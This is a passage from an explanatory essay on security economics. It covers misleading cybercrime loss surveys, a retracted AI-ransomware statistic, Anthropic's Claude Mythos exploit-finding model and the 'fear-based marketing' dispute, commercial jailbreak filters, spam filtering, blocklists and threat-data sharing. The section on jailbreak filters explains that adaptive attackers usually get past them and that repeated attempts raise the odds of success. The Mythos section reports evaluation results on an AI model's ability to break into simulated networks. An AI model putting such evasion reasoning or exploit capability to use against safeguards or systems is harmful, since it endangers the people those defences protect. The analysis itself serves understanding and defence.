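Security firms also advertise the threat with estimates of what cybercrime costs a country, and many of these come from surveys. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, two researchers at Microsoft, showed why such estimates can be wildly wrong even when nobody in the survey firm cheats. A survey asks *n* people what they lost and scales up the total to a population of *N*:

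estimated loss = (*N*/*n*) × (sum of all reported losses)

When a survey of 5,000 people is used to estimate losses for a population of 200 million, every reported dollar adds $40,000 to the estimate. In Florêncio and Herley's example, reproduced in SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012), one person who falsely claims to have lost $25,000 adds $1bn. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so no opposite error cancels this out. In some of the surveys Florêncio and Herley examined, one or two people accounted for 90% of the total. In an FTC survey of identity theft, two respondents' answers would have added $37bn, according to Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP's *Cybercrime and bad statistics* (2012).

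Opinion polls do not have this problem, since one respondent can only add one vote. Cybercrime surveys would have it even if everyone answered honestly, because a few victims suffer most of the losses. Suppose that in a country of 200 million people, one person in 100,000 loses $1m each year and everyone else loses nothing. The true national loss is $2bn. A survey of 5,000 people has about a 95% chance of including no victim and estimating the loss at zero. If it includes one victim, the estimate is $40bn, which is 20 times too high. The average over many surveys would be right, but people rarely see it, because vendors have no use for an estimate of zero and may put the $40bn one in every sales presentation.

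Exaggerated loss estimates can hurt a buyer even if the product works exactly as the vendor promised. Suppose a firm's true expected loss is $4,000 a year without protection, and its protection follows the simplest Gordon-Loeb curve from earlier, scaled so that the best spending is $1,000. That spending halves the expected loss to $2,000, for a total cost of $3,000. If a survey convinces the firm that its expected loss without protection is $40,000, it will spend about $5,325 under the same formula. Its true expected loss falls to about $630, but its total cost rises to nearly $6,000, so it would have been better off buying no protection.

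### A ransomware figure that fell apart

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which malware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Sloan, MIT's business school, and two at Safe Security, a security vendor. The paper advised companies to use more AI in their defences.

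The precise figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 attacks. The 2,272 were the attacks in 2024 by eight criminal groups that the authors classed as users of AI, including 815 by LockBit and 548 by RansomHub. If a group had used AI for anything, all its attacks counted as AI-driven, even those in which AI played no part.

The total was also wrong. The paper gave 2,811 as the number of recorded ransomware events, but that is exactly the number of attacks in 2024 by the ten groups in its own table of the leading "AI-associated" gangs. Two of the ten, Play and Medusa, carried out 539 of those attacks, and the other eight carried out the rest. The 80.83% was therefore the eight gangs' share of attacks by the ten, and it left out every other ransomware group.

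The evidence that the eight groups used AI was also thin. The paper cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, but none of them mention AI, as Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. For Akira, which had 314 attacks, the paper cited a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", and used that prediction to classify attacks from the year before. It also described WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered.

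The figure circulated for about six months. In September 2025 Sivesind, in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers of a trade publication that the figure was based on comprehensive, real-world data. At the end of October the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who works on ransomware incidents, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said that they usually began with stolen passwords or unpatched equipment, according to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

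The eight-group sum takes a minute with a calculator, but the correction depended on experts working unpaid. The vendor and the trade press both had some reason to leave the number uncorrected.

### Claude Mythos and "fear-based marketing"

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model generally. Anthropic had used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

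Anthropic worried most about what Mythos could do with a flaw after finding it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a paper from the company (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model could turn vulnerabilities into exploits, meaning working attacks, and link several of them into a complete break-in. Anthropic planned to develop safeguards on a less dangerous model first and offer Mythos-class models widely later. Willison, an independent software developer who had no access to Mythos, thought the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

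Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). He had a point about the incentives, because news that a company has built something too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity for its next product. But Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had an interest too.

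A self-interested warning can still be true, but it is weaker evidence than a disinterested one. Suppose the public thinks there is a 20% chance that a threat is real. A company that profits from alarm would warn 95% of the time if the threat were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the public's estimate only to 28%. A disinterested expert would warn 80% of the time if the threat were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so the expert's warning should raise the estimate to 67%. The company's motive is therefore a reason to discount its warning and look for better evidence, but not a reason to believe the threat is false, since even the company's warning raised the estimate slightly.

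A warning is also better evidence if it is expensive to give. A pop-up that announces a virus costs its maker nothing, while Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, though only for two months. On 9 June it released a public version, Fable 5, which used the same underlying model but passed risky requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker one, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. The delay and the price would fit a company that needed two months to build safeguards, but also one that wanted to build up demand.

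A scan of curl in May seemed to support Altman. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of phones, cars and other devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of its code. The scan produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After spending some hours on them, curl's security team concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it was much better than the AI tools he already used.

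He thought AI tools were far better at finding flaws than older code analysers, and tools other than Mythos had already led to 200 to 300 repairs in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Mythos was therefore searching a program that experts had checked for years and other AI tools had recently checked. It did much better on Firefox. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos, while Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, so it was not a neutral judge, but it had little to gain from exaggerating the number of flaws in its own browser.

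Curl also had more flaws to find. Six weeks after Stenberg's post, it fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, including one that was 25 years old (Paganini, 2026, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*). The security firm AISLE had found six of them. AISLE opened its announcement by recalling that Mythos had found only one, and beside this it invited readers to see what AISLE could find in their code.

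The AI Security Institute, which sells no security products, had provided better evidence about attacks in April. Besides completing the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, Mythos succeeded in 73% of expert-level exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one. In May a newer version completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. By December OpenAI's own models could break into the institute's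 hardened network.

The danger was real, then, even if the publicity was good for business. Stenberg's narrower complaint still has some support. He wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November, of which the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs. He thought the reports described the code accurately, but that the service labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. But he also wrote that made-up AI reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far that year. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) explained that curl had brought forward a release in October to fix 22 of those vulnerabilities, including one of high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021.

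If defenders use their head start well, there will be little damage and Anthropic's warning will look exaggerated. The absence of attacks is therefore a poor test of whether Anthropic was right. Tests of the model itself are much better, and a government paid for the most useful tests of Mythos.

### Filters for sale

Even when a threat is real, a product sold to counter it may do little. Several firms sell jailbreak filters to companies that build chatbots or AI agents on someone else's model. They typically promise that the filters will catch nearly all known jailbreaks, add little delay and rarely block honest customers. They also promise updates as new attacks appear, much as antivirus firms did with new virus signatures.

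Researchers who adapted their attacks to a defence have usually got past it, even when it had blocked nearly everything on a fixed list of known jailbreaks. A vendor can truthfully advertise the result on the fixed list. But even if a filter really does stop 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and a better chance if they learn from each failure.

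Customers who want to check the filter will probably try jailbreaks they find online, but the vendor has probably trained it on those, so the test tells them little. Everyday use doesn't tell them much either. The filter in the earlier example flagged about 10,000 harmless conversations along with 90 real cases. If the vendor's monthly report counts every flag as a blocked attack, the customer will see about 10,000 attacks when the filter caught only 90, and the vendor may believe the number too. Office Depot's customers could have had another shop examine their computers, but few companies will pay someone to read 10,000 flagged conversations.

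A money-back guarantee, which can reassure the buyer of a used car, helps less here because the customer may never find out that a jailbreak worked. A better test would follow the television station's example and use cases with known answers. The tester would send the filter many harmless messages to count its false alarms, then hire skilled attackers with no ties to the vendor and give them time to adapt. A shop with one chatbot is unlikely to pay for that. A single published test would serve every shop considering the same filter, but each would rather another shop paid for it.

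## Spam filtering: the mail provider pays

Users can judge a spam filter by opening their inbox, but they can hardly tell how well their antivirus works. They see every unwanted message that gets through, though they are less likely to notice a genuine message that the filter has wrongly hidden. If too much spam arrives, they can open an account elsewhere for free. Mail providers therefore had a reason to build good filters, even though few of their users paid specifically for filtering.

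Mail providers pay for spam filtering out of the revenue that funds the mailbox. Yahoo and Google show advertisements to their users, while internet providers include a mailbox in the monthly subscription. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts and each brings in $5 of advertising a year. If a bad filter would drive away 4% of users, the provider would lose $20m a year, so a good filter is worth up to that much annually.

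### How one complaint protects every account

A filter usually starts with the sender's network address and refuses mail from machines known for spam. Then it scores the text of whatever is left. One common method compares how often each word appears in spam and in genuine mail:

odds of spam = starting odds × (frequency of word 1 in spam / its frequency in genuine mail) × (the same for word 2) × ...

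Suppose half of the mail at this stage is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. If "pills" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of genuine mail, a message containing it has odds of 50 to 1. If the message also contains "refill", which appears in 2% of spam and 0.5% of genuine mail, the odds rise to 200 to 1. Adding "meeting", which appears in 0.1% of spam and 3% of genuine mail, lowers them to less than 7 to 1, which is why spammers learned to paste in harmless text.

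The provider has to keep re-estimating these frequencies, and its users supply the data for free. Whenever a user clicks "report spam", the filter gets another labelled example and uses it for all accounts.

A large provider can block spam sooner because it collects user reports faster. Suppose a spammer sends 10 million copies of a message, one recipient in 1,000 reports it, and a provider's filter needs 20 reports before it blocks the rest. A provider with a third of the world's mailboxes gets 3.3 million copies and has its 20 reports after about 20,000 of them, so it blocks the remaining 99.4%. A provider with one mailbox in 1,000 gets 10,000 copies and about ten reports, so its filter never blocks the message. The large provider also spreads its fixed costs over more accounts. A filtering team that costs $50m a year works out at 5 cents per account for a provider with a billion accounts,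 and $50 per account for one with a million.

The economist Joshua Gans wrote in a Digitopoly post, *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), that Yahoo, Microsoft and Google had large shares of the email market because their filters were good and improved with scale. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson, Barton and colleagues likewise expected that spam would drive people to webmail and that firms like Google and Microsoft might be the long-term winners. Free storage and convenience surely helped too. But spam gave the largest providers an advantage that a newcomer could not easily match, so they had less reason than their users to want spam to disappear. Small providers could catch up somewhat by buying a filter or exchanging data with others.

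### Twenty billion dollars of harm for 200 million of sales

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20bn a year. Other authors often put the figure at $50bn. Rao and Reiley also concluded that spammers and the merchants who hire them take in about $200m a year worldwide, based on the work of computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations and watched their sales.

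Most of the $20bn is lost time. By Gans's account, this part of the estimate is based on a person taking five seconds to deal with each spam message that gets past the filter, with the time valued at $25 an hour, which gives $14bn. That implies about 1.1 billion such messages a day. (Gans's post gives 900,000 a day, which would cost only about $11m a year and must be a slip for 900 million or so.) The other $6.5bn is a guess at what businesses spend on anti-spam technology, and roughly equals Symantec's yearly revenue.

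Dividing $20bn by $200m gives what Rao and Reiley call the externality ratio, about 100 to 1. For every dollar that a customer pays for pills or fake watches advertised by spam, other people lose about $100. This ratio is much higher than the one for driving a car, and higher than the one for stealing a car. A car thief gets something worth a fair part of what the victim lost, while a spammer wastes the time of millions of people to make a single sale.

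The ratio is uncertain. It assumes that people spend five seconds on each spam message, but when Gans asked some other people, their answer was closer to one second. At one second, the cost in time falls to $2.8bn, the total to $9.3bn and the ratio to about 47 to 1. The $6.5bn technology estimate is also uncertain. Anderson and colleagues say only that the world probably spent more than $1bn on spam prevention. With $1bn and one second, the ratio would be 19 to 1. However, the ratio compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so counting everyone's costs would raise it.

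Even 19 to 1 would be very wasteful. But the ratio is an average, so it does not show how much society would save if one spammer stopped. Users would have fewer messages to delete, but providers would still need nearly all of their filters to stop the remaining spammers.

Rao and Reiley also estimated that without private spending on anti-spam technology, users would get 100 times as much spam, which would cost over $1tn a year. They warned against taking this literally, because few people would use email at all under those conditions. Gans used the same point to argue that if nobody would ever bear the $1tn, then $8bn to $20bn a year is the price of a system in which strangers can write to you. He thought the people who benefit should pay for it, and that the government had no more reason to spend money on spam than on other business costs. People could also move to closed systems such as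 Facebook, where strangers have less access.

His argument works well for the provider's spending, since users who want open email fund it by viewing advertisements or paying for subscriptions. It works less well for the spammers, who are not a cost of doing business like rent or electricity, because the authorities could arrest them.

### Filters and arrests

Anderson and colleagues compared what the world spends on protection with what it spends on catching offenders. For 2010 to 2012 they estimated yearly spending of $3.4bn on antivirus and $1bn on patching software, and "hazarded" a further $10bn for companies' other defences. They put law enforcement at $400m, about half of it American. British police had about $15m a year. Police thus received less than a tenth of what went on antivirus and patching alone, and if the $10bn guess is right, protection as a whole cost 36 times as much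 as policing. (The authors deliberately gave no totals, because some of their figures are so rough.)

The paper's starkest example was spam. A single botnet sent about a third of all spam in 2010, yet its owners made only about $2.7m. Arresting a few people would probably have cost much less than filtering their messages, but the Russian state had not cooperated enough for police to do it. The paper concluded that the world should spend less on guarding against computer crime and "an awful lot more" on catching and punishing the criminals.

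Seven years later, Anderson and eight colleagues repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and reached a similar conclusion. New kinds of computer crime cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defence against the botnets and other tools behind online crime cost tens of dollars. In *Plus Ça Change*, a talk about the findings, Clayton (2019) listed law enforcement budgets among the things that had not changed since 2012. He said criminals still believed, mostly correctly, that they would not be caught.

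Losses may be small because the defences are large, as Rao and Reiley's $1tn figure suggests, so these comparisons do not prove that filters waste money. Deciding whether to move money from filters to police would require knowing how much crime one more arrest prevents and how quickly someone else takes over the arrested person's business.

Incentives help explain the imbalance, though its size is harder to measure. If Google spends $10m on its filter, its own users benefit. If it spends the same amount helping to catch a spammer, its competitors' users benefit too. Each provider therefore has much more reason to pay for a filter than for arrests. Police in the spammer's country also have little reason to spend their budget on him if few of his victims live there.

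### Blocklists: free for small users, paid for by large ones

A small organisation with its own mail server can't train a filter on a billion accounts, but it can consult a blocklist, a public list of network addresses that send spam. When a machine at the address 1.2.3.4 tries to deliver a message, the server reverses the order of the four numbers and looks up a name such as 4.3.2.1.dnsbl.example.com, much as a browser looks up a website. An answer such as 127.0.0.2 means that the address is on the list, and the server can refuse the message before receiving the text.

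Steve Linford founded Spamhaus, the best-known operator, in London in 1998. It is now a non-profit based in Andorra and reports that its data protects 4.5 billion users. Small and medium-sized organisations may query its public servers for free for non-commercial use. Its terms require internet providers, commercial filtering services and anyone with heavy traffic to subscribe. A partner company, Spamhaus Technology, supplies the paid data and says that more than 80 public servers answer billions of free queries.

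SURBL, another blocklist, limits free use to 1,000 users or 250,000 messages a day. Its *Usage Policy* says that revenue from the paid service keeps the project going.

This arrangement solves part of the free-riding problem. Like an antivirus laboratory, a blocklist is expensive to compile but cheap to share with one more user. The operator can see how many queries come from each network, so it knows whom to charge. Spamhaus refuses queries whose origin it can't identify, because otherwise a large company could hide among the small users. Free users also make the list more valuable to subscribers, because being listed hurts a spammer more when more servers consult the list.

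Operators without such income have sometimes shut down in ways that disrupted email. *DNSBL Practice* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012), a guide for blocklist operators, reports that several lists closed by listing every address on the internet, in some cases without warning. Tens of thousands of mail servers may use a popular list, and many of their administrators never check whether it still works, so an operator who has given up keeps paying to answer their queries. Listing every address alerts the administrators by making their servers refuse all mail, but people who had nothing to do with the list lose messages.

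### Charging people to get off the list

Some blocklist operators charged the people on their lists instead. According to *UCEPROTECT Scam*, a post by the website security firm Sucuri, UCEPROTECT removes an address from its basic list seven days after the spam stops, but will remove it immediately for 89 Swiss francs (about $100). UCEPROTECT said the service can't be free because outside companies process the orders.

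The fee gives the operator a reason to list innocent people. Suppose a list holds 10,000 addresses and 5% of the owners pay 89 francs, bringing in 44,500 francs. The operator then loosens its rules and adds 2,000 addresses that never sent spam. Their owners have customers waiting for replies, so 30% of them pay, bringing in another 53,400 francs. The operator's income more than doubles even though the list is now less accurate. The people who run mail servers that use the list might eventually notice, but they pay nothing for it and, as with the closed lists, may not be checking it.

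UCEPROTECT (2011) defended its removal procedure as a deterrent. It wrote that on lists with free removal, one could easily find addresses whose owners had removed them 40 to 50 times in a year, only for them to reappear two or three days later. It claimed that owners who had been through its own procedure rarely came back, because they had learned to secure their machines.

This argument has some merit, because owners of infected computers had little reason to clean them and a $100 charge gives them one. But a traffic fine works better when the officer doesn't keep the money, and UCEPROTECT both decided who had offended and benefited from the decision. Lewis and Sergeant also point out that an automated list can safely remove anyone who asks, since it will catch a real spammer again almost immediately. They consider it entirely proper to charge a list's users, but write that charging the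 people on it "steers perilously close to notions of extortion". Their guide forbids such fees and recommends that mail administrators avoid lists that charge them. An industry group, M3AAWG, also strongly discourages the fees, as Ramasubramanian (2021) noted in a discussion about whether a European internet registry should display UCEPROTECT's listings. Neither Lewis and Sergeant nor M3AAWG can enforce these recommendations, so a list loses its power only if mail administrators stop using it.

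### Making senders pay for each message

Spam exists because sending one more message costs almost nothing. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich and colleagues took over part of a working botnet and changed the links in its spam to point to a harmless copy of the pharmacy site it advertised. Nearly 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, or less than $8 per million messages. A charge of one thousandth of a cent per message would have exceeded that revenue, while costing someone who sends 40 emails a day about 15 cents a year.

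Real postage would mean collecting these tiny sums from every sender in the world, which could easily cost more than the sums themselves. In 1992 Dwork and Naor proposed an alternative, now known as proof of work, as Laurie and Clayton (2004) recount. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle for each message, and the recipient's computer can quickly check the answer. An ordinary user would not notice a few seconds of computing, but a spammer with millions of messages to send would run out of time.

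Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to restrain spammers who use hijacked computers and so pay nothing for the computing. Both calculations led to similar levels of difficulty, but Laurie and Clayton found a problem when they looked at how much mail real senders send.

In Laurie and Clayton's slides, 93.5% of machines sent fewer than 75 messages a day. If each message requires a puzzle that takes about 49 seconds, a machine running around the clock can send 1,750 messages a day, and only 0.13% of machines exceeded that. If the puzzle takes nearly six minutes, the limit is 250 a day, and 1.56% exceeded it. But real users' machines don't run all night as spammers' do, and when measured by the hour, 1% of senders exceeded the looser limit and 13% the stricter one. Some of these were mailing lists, which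 one could exempt, but the rest were people who would have to wait to send their mail.

Hijacked machines would still get a lot of spam through. A million of them could send 1.75 billion messages a day under the looser limit, and their owners would pay for the electricity. According to CircleID, Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable. Camp and Liu tried to fix it by giving easy puzzles to machines with a good record and hard ones to newcomers, since a machine that has just begun to send mail is more than 95% likely to be sending spam. That might work, but a provider that knows which machines have a good record can use that knowledge in its filter without any puzzles.

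### Three banks

Spammers could steal computing time, but they also needed banks willing to process card payments, which were harder to obtain. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues traced the whole business from the message to the sale. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months, identified who registered the web addresses and hosted the shops, and bought more than 100 of the products to see which banks received the payments.

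Web addresses and hosting were cheap, and a spammer who lost either could replace it within hours. Banks were harder to replace because few would accept such a risky business, so a merchant who lost one had to spend time and money finding another. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replicas and software in the study.

The owners of the brands that spammers counterfeited had the best reason to act on this. They could make a test purchase, identify the bank and complain to Visa or Mastercard, which could penalise the bank. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy and colleagues found that sustained complaints got merchants' accounts closed and badly disrupted some of the businesses. Merchants responded by screening their customers for test buyers. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, intellectual property crimes, including the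 sale of patent-infringing drugs, had declined by 2019, though smartphones, cheaper legal alternatives and better filters may also have contributed.

Test purchases are far cheaper than filtering the world's email, but the brand owners paid for them to protect their own sales and had no reason to pursue spammers who weren't selling their brands. The method also works only when the spammer takes card payments, so it does not stop someone who uses email to steal passwords or to persuade a company's accountant to transfer money to the wrong account.

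### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

Proof of work needed worldwide agreement on a new system, but by the 2020s a few providers ran so many mailboxes that they could set conditions for senders themselves. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced rules for bulk senders, which Google defined as anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. From February 2024 bulk senders had to prove that their mail came from the stated domain, offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages.

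A company proves where its mail comes from by publishing a list of the servers allowed to send it and adding a cryptographic signature to each message. It also publishes a policy on what receivers should do with messages that fail these checks. This costs little per message, but the sender has to pay for setup and maintenance. The mail provider can then filter mail using the sending domain's record, even when the mail arrives from a new IP address.

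Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 265 billion. If both figures cover the same period, about 140 billion such messages still arrived. Google had already reported a 75% fall after a milder requirement in 2022.

These are Google's own figures, and they measure compliance rather than harm, so they don't show how much the rules reduced people's financial losses. A newsletter that adds a signature reduces the number of unauthenticated messages without making anyone safer, and a fraudster can register his own domain and sign his mail correctly. The rules do make it harder to impersonate a bank's exact address, and they tie a sender's bad reputation to its domain.

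Google and Yahoo could impose the rules because every business that relies on email needs to reach their users. Spam had helped to concentrate email in the hands of a few large providers, and this concentration made it possible to shift part of the cost to senders. It also lets two companies decide what a charity or a small shop must do to get its newsletter delivered.

### Whose users are the victims

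The mail provider pays for spam filtering willingly because spam annoys its own users. It will spend about as much as keeping those users happy is worth to it, and, as Gans observes, it has no reason to do more than they want.

A provider has much less to lose when its user sends spam to strangers. Blocklists partly correct this. If a provider tolerates spammers, a blocklist operator can list its servers, and mail from its honest customers then stops arriving too. Lewis and Sergeant note that some lists deliberately cover more addresses than they have evidence against, which also blocks genuine mail. This is hard on the honest customers, but the provider wants to keep them, so their complaints give it a reason to act against spam sent to strangers.

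Blocklists work because a receiving server can refuse all mail from a badly run network. AI developers also fund their own defences, but the victim of a fraud written with a model can't refuse the model's output in the same way, and usually can't tell which developer's model wrote it.

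## Shared threat data and the companies that took without giving

Computer security companies learn about many attacks from one another. One company may find a new piece of malware, while another finds the address of a fake banking website. Finding these takes staff and equipment, but sharing a copy costs almost nothing.

Suppose there are ten antivirus firms, and a sample of a new virus is worth $20 to each. A firm that keeps its samples to itself will spend up to $20 to find one, although the ten firms together would gain $200 if it were shared. If a sample costs $100 to find, no firm looks for it. If it costs $15, all ten firms may look for it separately, which wastes up to $135.

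If firms share everything they find, they avoid duplicating work but encourage free riding. A firm that gives away a sample also helps its rivals' products catch up with its own. Antivirus firms have still swapped samples since the early 1990s, mostly on the understanding that those who receive samples also supply them.

### VirusTotal's rule of 2016

VirusTotal turned this understanding into a public service in 2004. Anyone can upload a suspicious file to its website and see the results from dozens of antivirus scanners. The antivirus firms supplied the scanners and received new malware samples in return, as VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) explains. By 2016 Google owned the service, which received about 1.2 million files a day and checked them with about 60 scanners, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*.

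VirusTotal also sold access to the files and the scanners' verdicts, and a security company could subscribe without supplying a scanner. SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry* describes how some newer firms used this access. When their product found a suspicious file, it could automatically retrieve the verdicts from VirusTotal and present the result to the customer as its own. Such a firm needed no laboratory because it was paying to use the verdicts of about 60 others.

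The older firms also objected to the newcomers' advertising. Some newcomers told customers that antivirus was dead, and used VirusTotal's results to show that the older products missed a lot of malware. (VirusTotal forbids such comparisons, because it runs only part of each product.)

On 4 May 2016 VirusTotal announced that companies with scanners would have to add them to its public website to receive the other scanners' verdicts. New scanners would also need a certificate or an independent review that followed the practices of AMTSO, a standards body made up almost entirely of antivirus vendors and testers.

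Symantec and Trend Micro welcomed the rule. The Christian Science Monitor reported that SentinelOne, one of the newer firms, had lost its access and that CrowdStrike was negotiating to keep its own. Cylance's chief executive said that his firm did not use VirusTotal to scan files, and that many companies had good reason to keep their verdicts from competitors, who "would steal all of our convictions". The older firms similarly complained that the newcomers were taking their verdicts.

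Palo Alto Networks (2016) told customers that nothing would change for them, because the company would still receive the files and reached its own verdicts. So the rule left the raw samples on sale and restricted only the verdicts, which account for most of the laboratories' work.

The rule also gave the established firms some power over who could compete with them. SecurityWeek thought it would shut out most of the newer companies. Their products watched how programs behaved on a customer's machine, so even a willing company might not have a file scanner to contribute. AMTSO's members were also mostly the firms that the newer companies were trying to displace. A cash fee would have been easier for the newer companies to pay, but it would not have produced any new verdicts.

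VirusTotal has kept the rule. The price list it announced in October 2025 gives individual researchers free access and offers small teams a tier starting at $5,000 a year (VirusTotal, 2025). Firms that contribute a scanner get a free "feed of blindspots", presumably the malware their own scanner missed, and discounts that depend on how much they contribute. The list has no tier for security vendors that contribute no detections.

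### Copied verdicts

A contributor can also free ride by supplying a scanner, as the rule requires, that mostly copies other scanners' results.

Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus firm, tested in 2010 whether other vendors were copying its detections. It wrote 20 harmless programs, set its own product to flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other vendors were flagging files from those ten, according to WeLiveSecurity, a blog run by Kaspersky's competitor ESET.

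ESET was not among the 14, and it thought the result looked worse than it was. Several of the vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. At least one had called them suspicious only in its online scanner, which ESET found defensible as a short-term warning. A laboratory that receives tens of thousands of samples a day can't examine each by hand, so it may flag a file because a competitor has, then withdraw the warning later. ESET also complained that Kaspersky had gone straight to the press. But the two firms soon agreed on the main points. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, an analyst from each wrote that sites that check a file with many scanners were useful as long as nobody relied on their results instead of examining the file.

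Copying makes agreement between scanners much less informative. If three scanners each wrongly flag one clean file in 1,000 and work independently, all three will flag one clean file in a billion. If two of them copy the third, all three will flag one in 1,000. The user sees three warnings in both cases.

Sharing threat data also lets an attacker turn the sharing system against its members. In 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of doing this for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said its engineers took important files found on many PCs, added malicious code, and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. If competitors' products began flagging the doctored file, they might also flag the genuine one and disable it on customers' computers. The two said that the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that Eugene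 Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, ordered some of the attacks because he thought smaller rivals were stealing his work.

Kaspersky denied all of this and said it had itself been a victim in 2012. The evidence below does not prove the allegation, though it shows that somebody was making such files. In March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined printer software on many customers' machines, and over the next few months Microsoft's researchers found thousands of genuine files that someone had altered to look malicious. But Reuters had no evidence that Kaspersky was behind the printer incident. SecurityWeek reported that a manager at Symantec, which had investigated the attacks, said it had some suspects and Kaspersky was not one of them. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin doubted that any vendor would bother to make such files, since the benefit would be small.

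The victims responded by checking more. AVG built filters to catch doctored samples, and VirusTotal asked major software makers for details of their genuine files so that it could mark mistaken warnings. Such checks cost money, so a firm has to spend money to use shared data safely even when it receives the data for free.

### Phishing sites that one firm knew about and another was paid to remove

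Banks hire specialist firms to take down phishing sites, which imitate the bank to steal customers' passwords. These firms can usually remove a site within a day of learning about it. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, investigated why the sites nevertheless lasted for days on average. They obtained lists of phishing addresses covering six months from several sources, including two take-down firms that did not share their lists with each other.

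Each firm often knew about sites that imitated the other's clients. Moore told Harvard Magazine that more than a third of the pages imitating banks were unknown to the firm hired to remove them. Sites the firm never learned of lasted about five days longer, and those it learned of later than someone else lasted two days longer on average. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, Clayton estimated the extra money at risk at $326m a year. The estimate comes from a model he called "rough and ready", not a count of thefts, but it covers only two firms' lists, and several other firms were in the business.

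A phishing site's address is worth nothing to a take-down firm if the site imitates a competitor's client. Passing it on would cost the firm nothing directly but would make the competitor look quicker. The bank can't easily see which sites its contractor has missed, so it doesn't know to complain. Moore and Clayton thought the banks could force the firms to share, since the banks paid them and would benefit most.

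Eric Olson of Cyveillance, one of the take-down firms, replied that this would backfire. He argued that finding phishing sites quickly takes a lot of investment. If the best firms had to give the results to "feebler competitors", they would invest in other products instead and leave the banks with the worst firms.

Moore and Clayton then proposed a way to pay for the sharing, in Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*. Every firm would send its full list to a trusted third party, which would immediately pass the combined list to all members. An auditor would periodically work out who had helped whom. Suppose 500 sites imitate firm A's client, and A finds 400 of them and gets the other 100 from firm B. Another 500 imitate B's client, and B finds 300 and gets the other 200 from A. A has given 100 more useful addresses than it received, so at a finder's fee of $50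 each, B would pay A $5,000.

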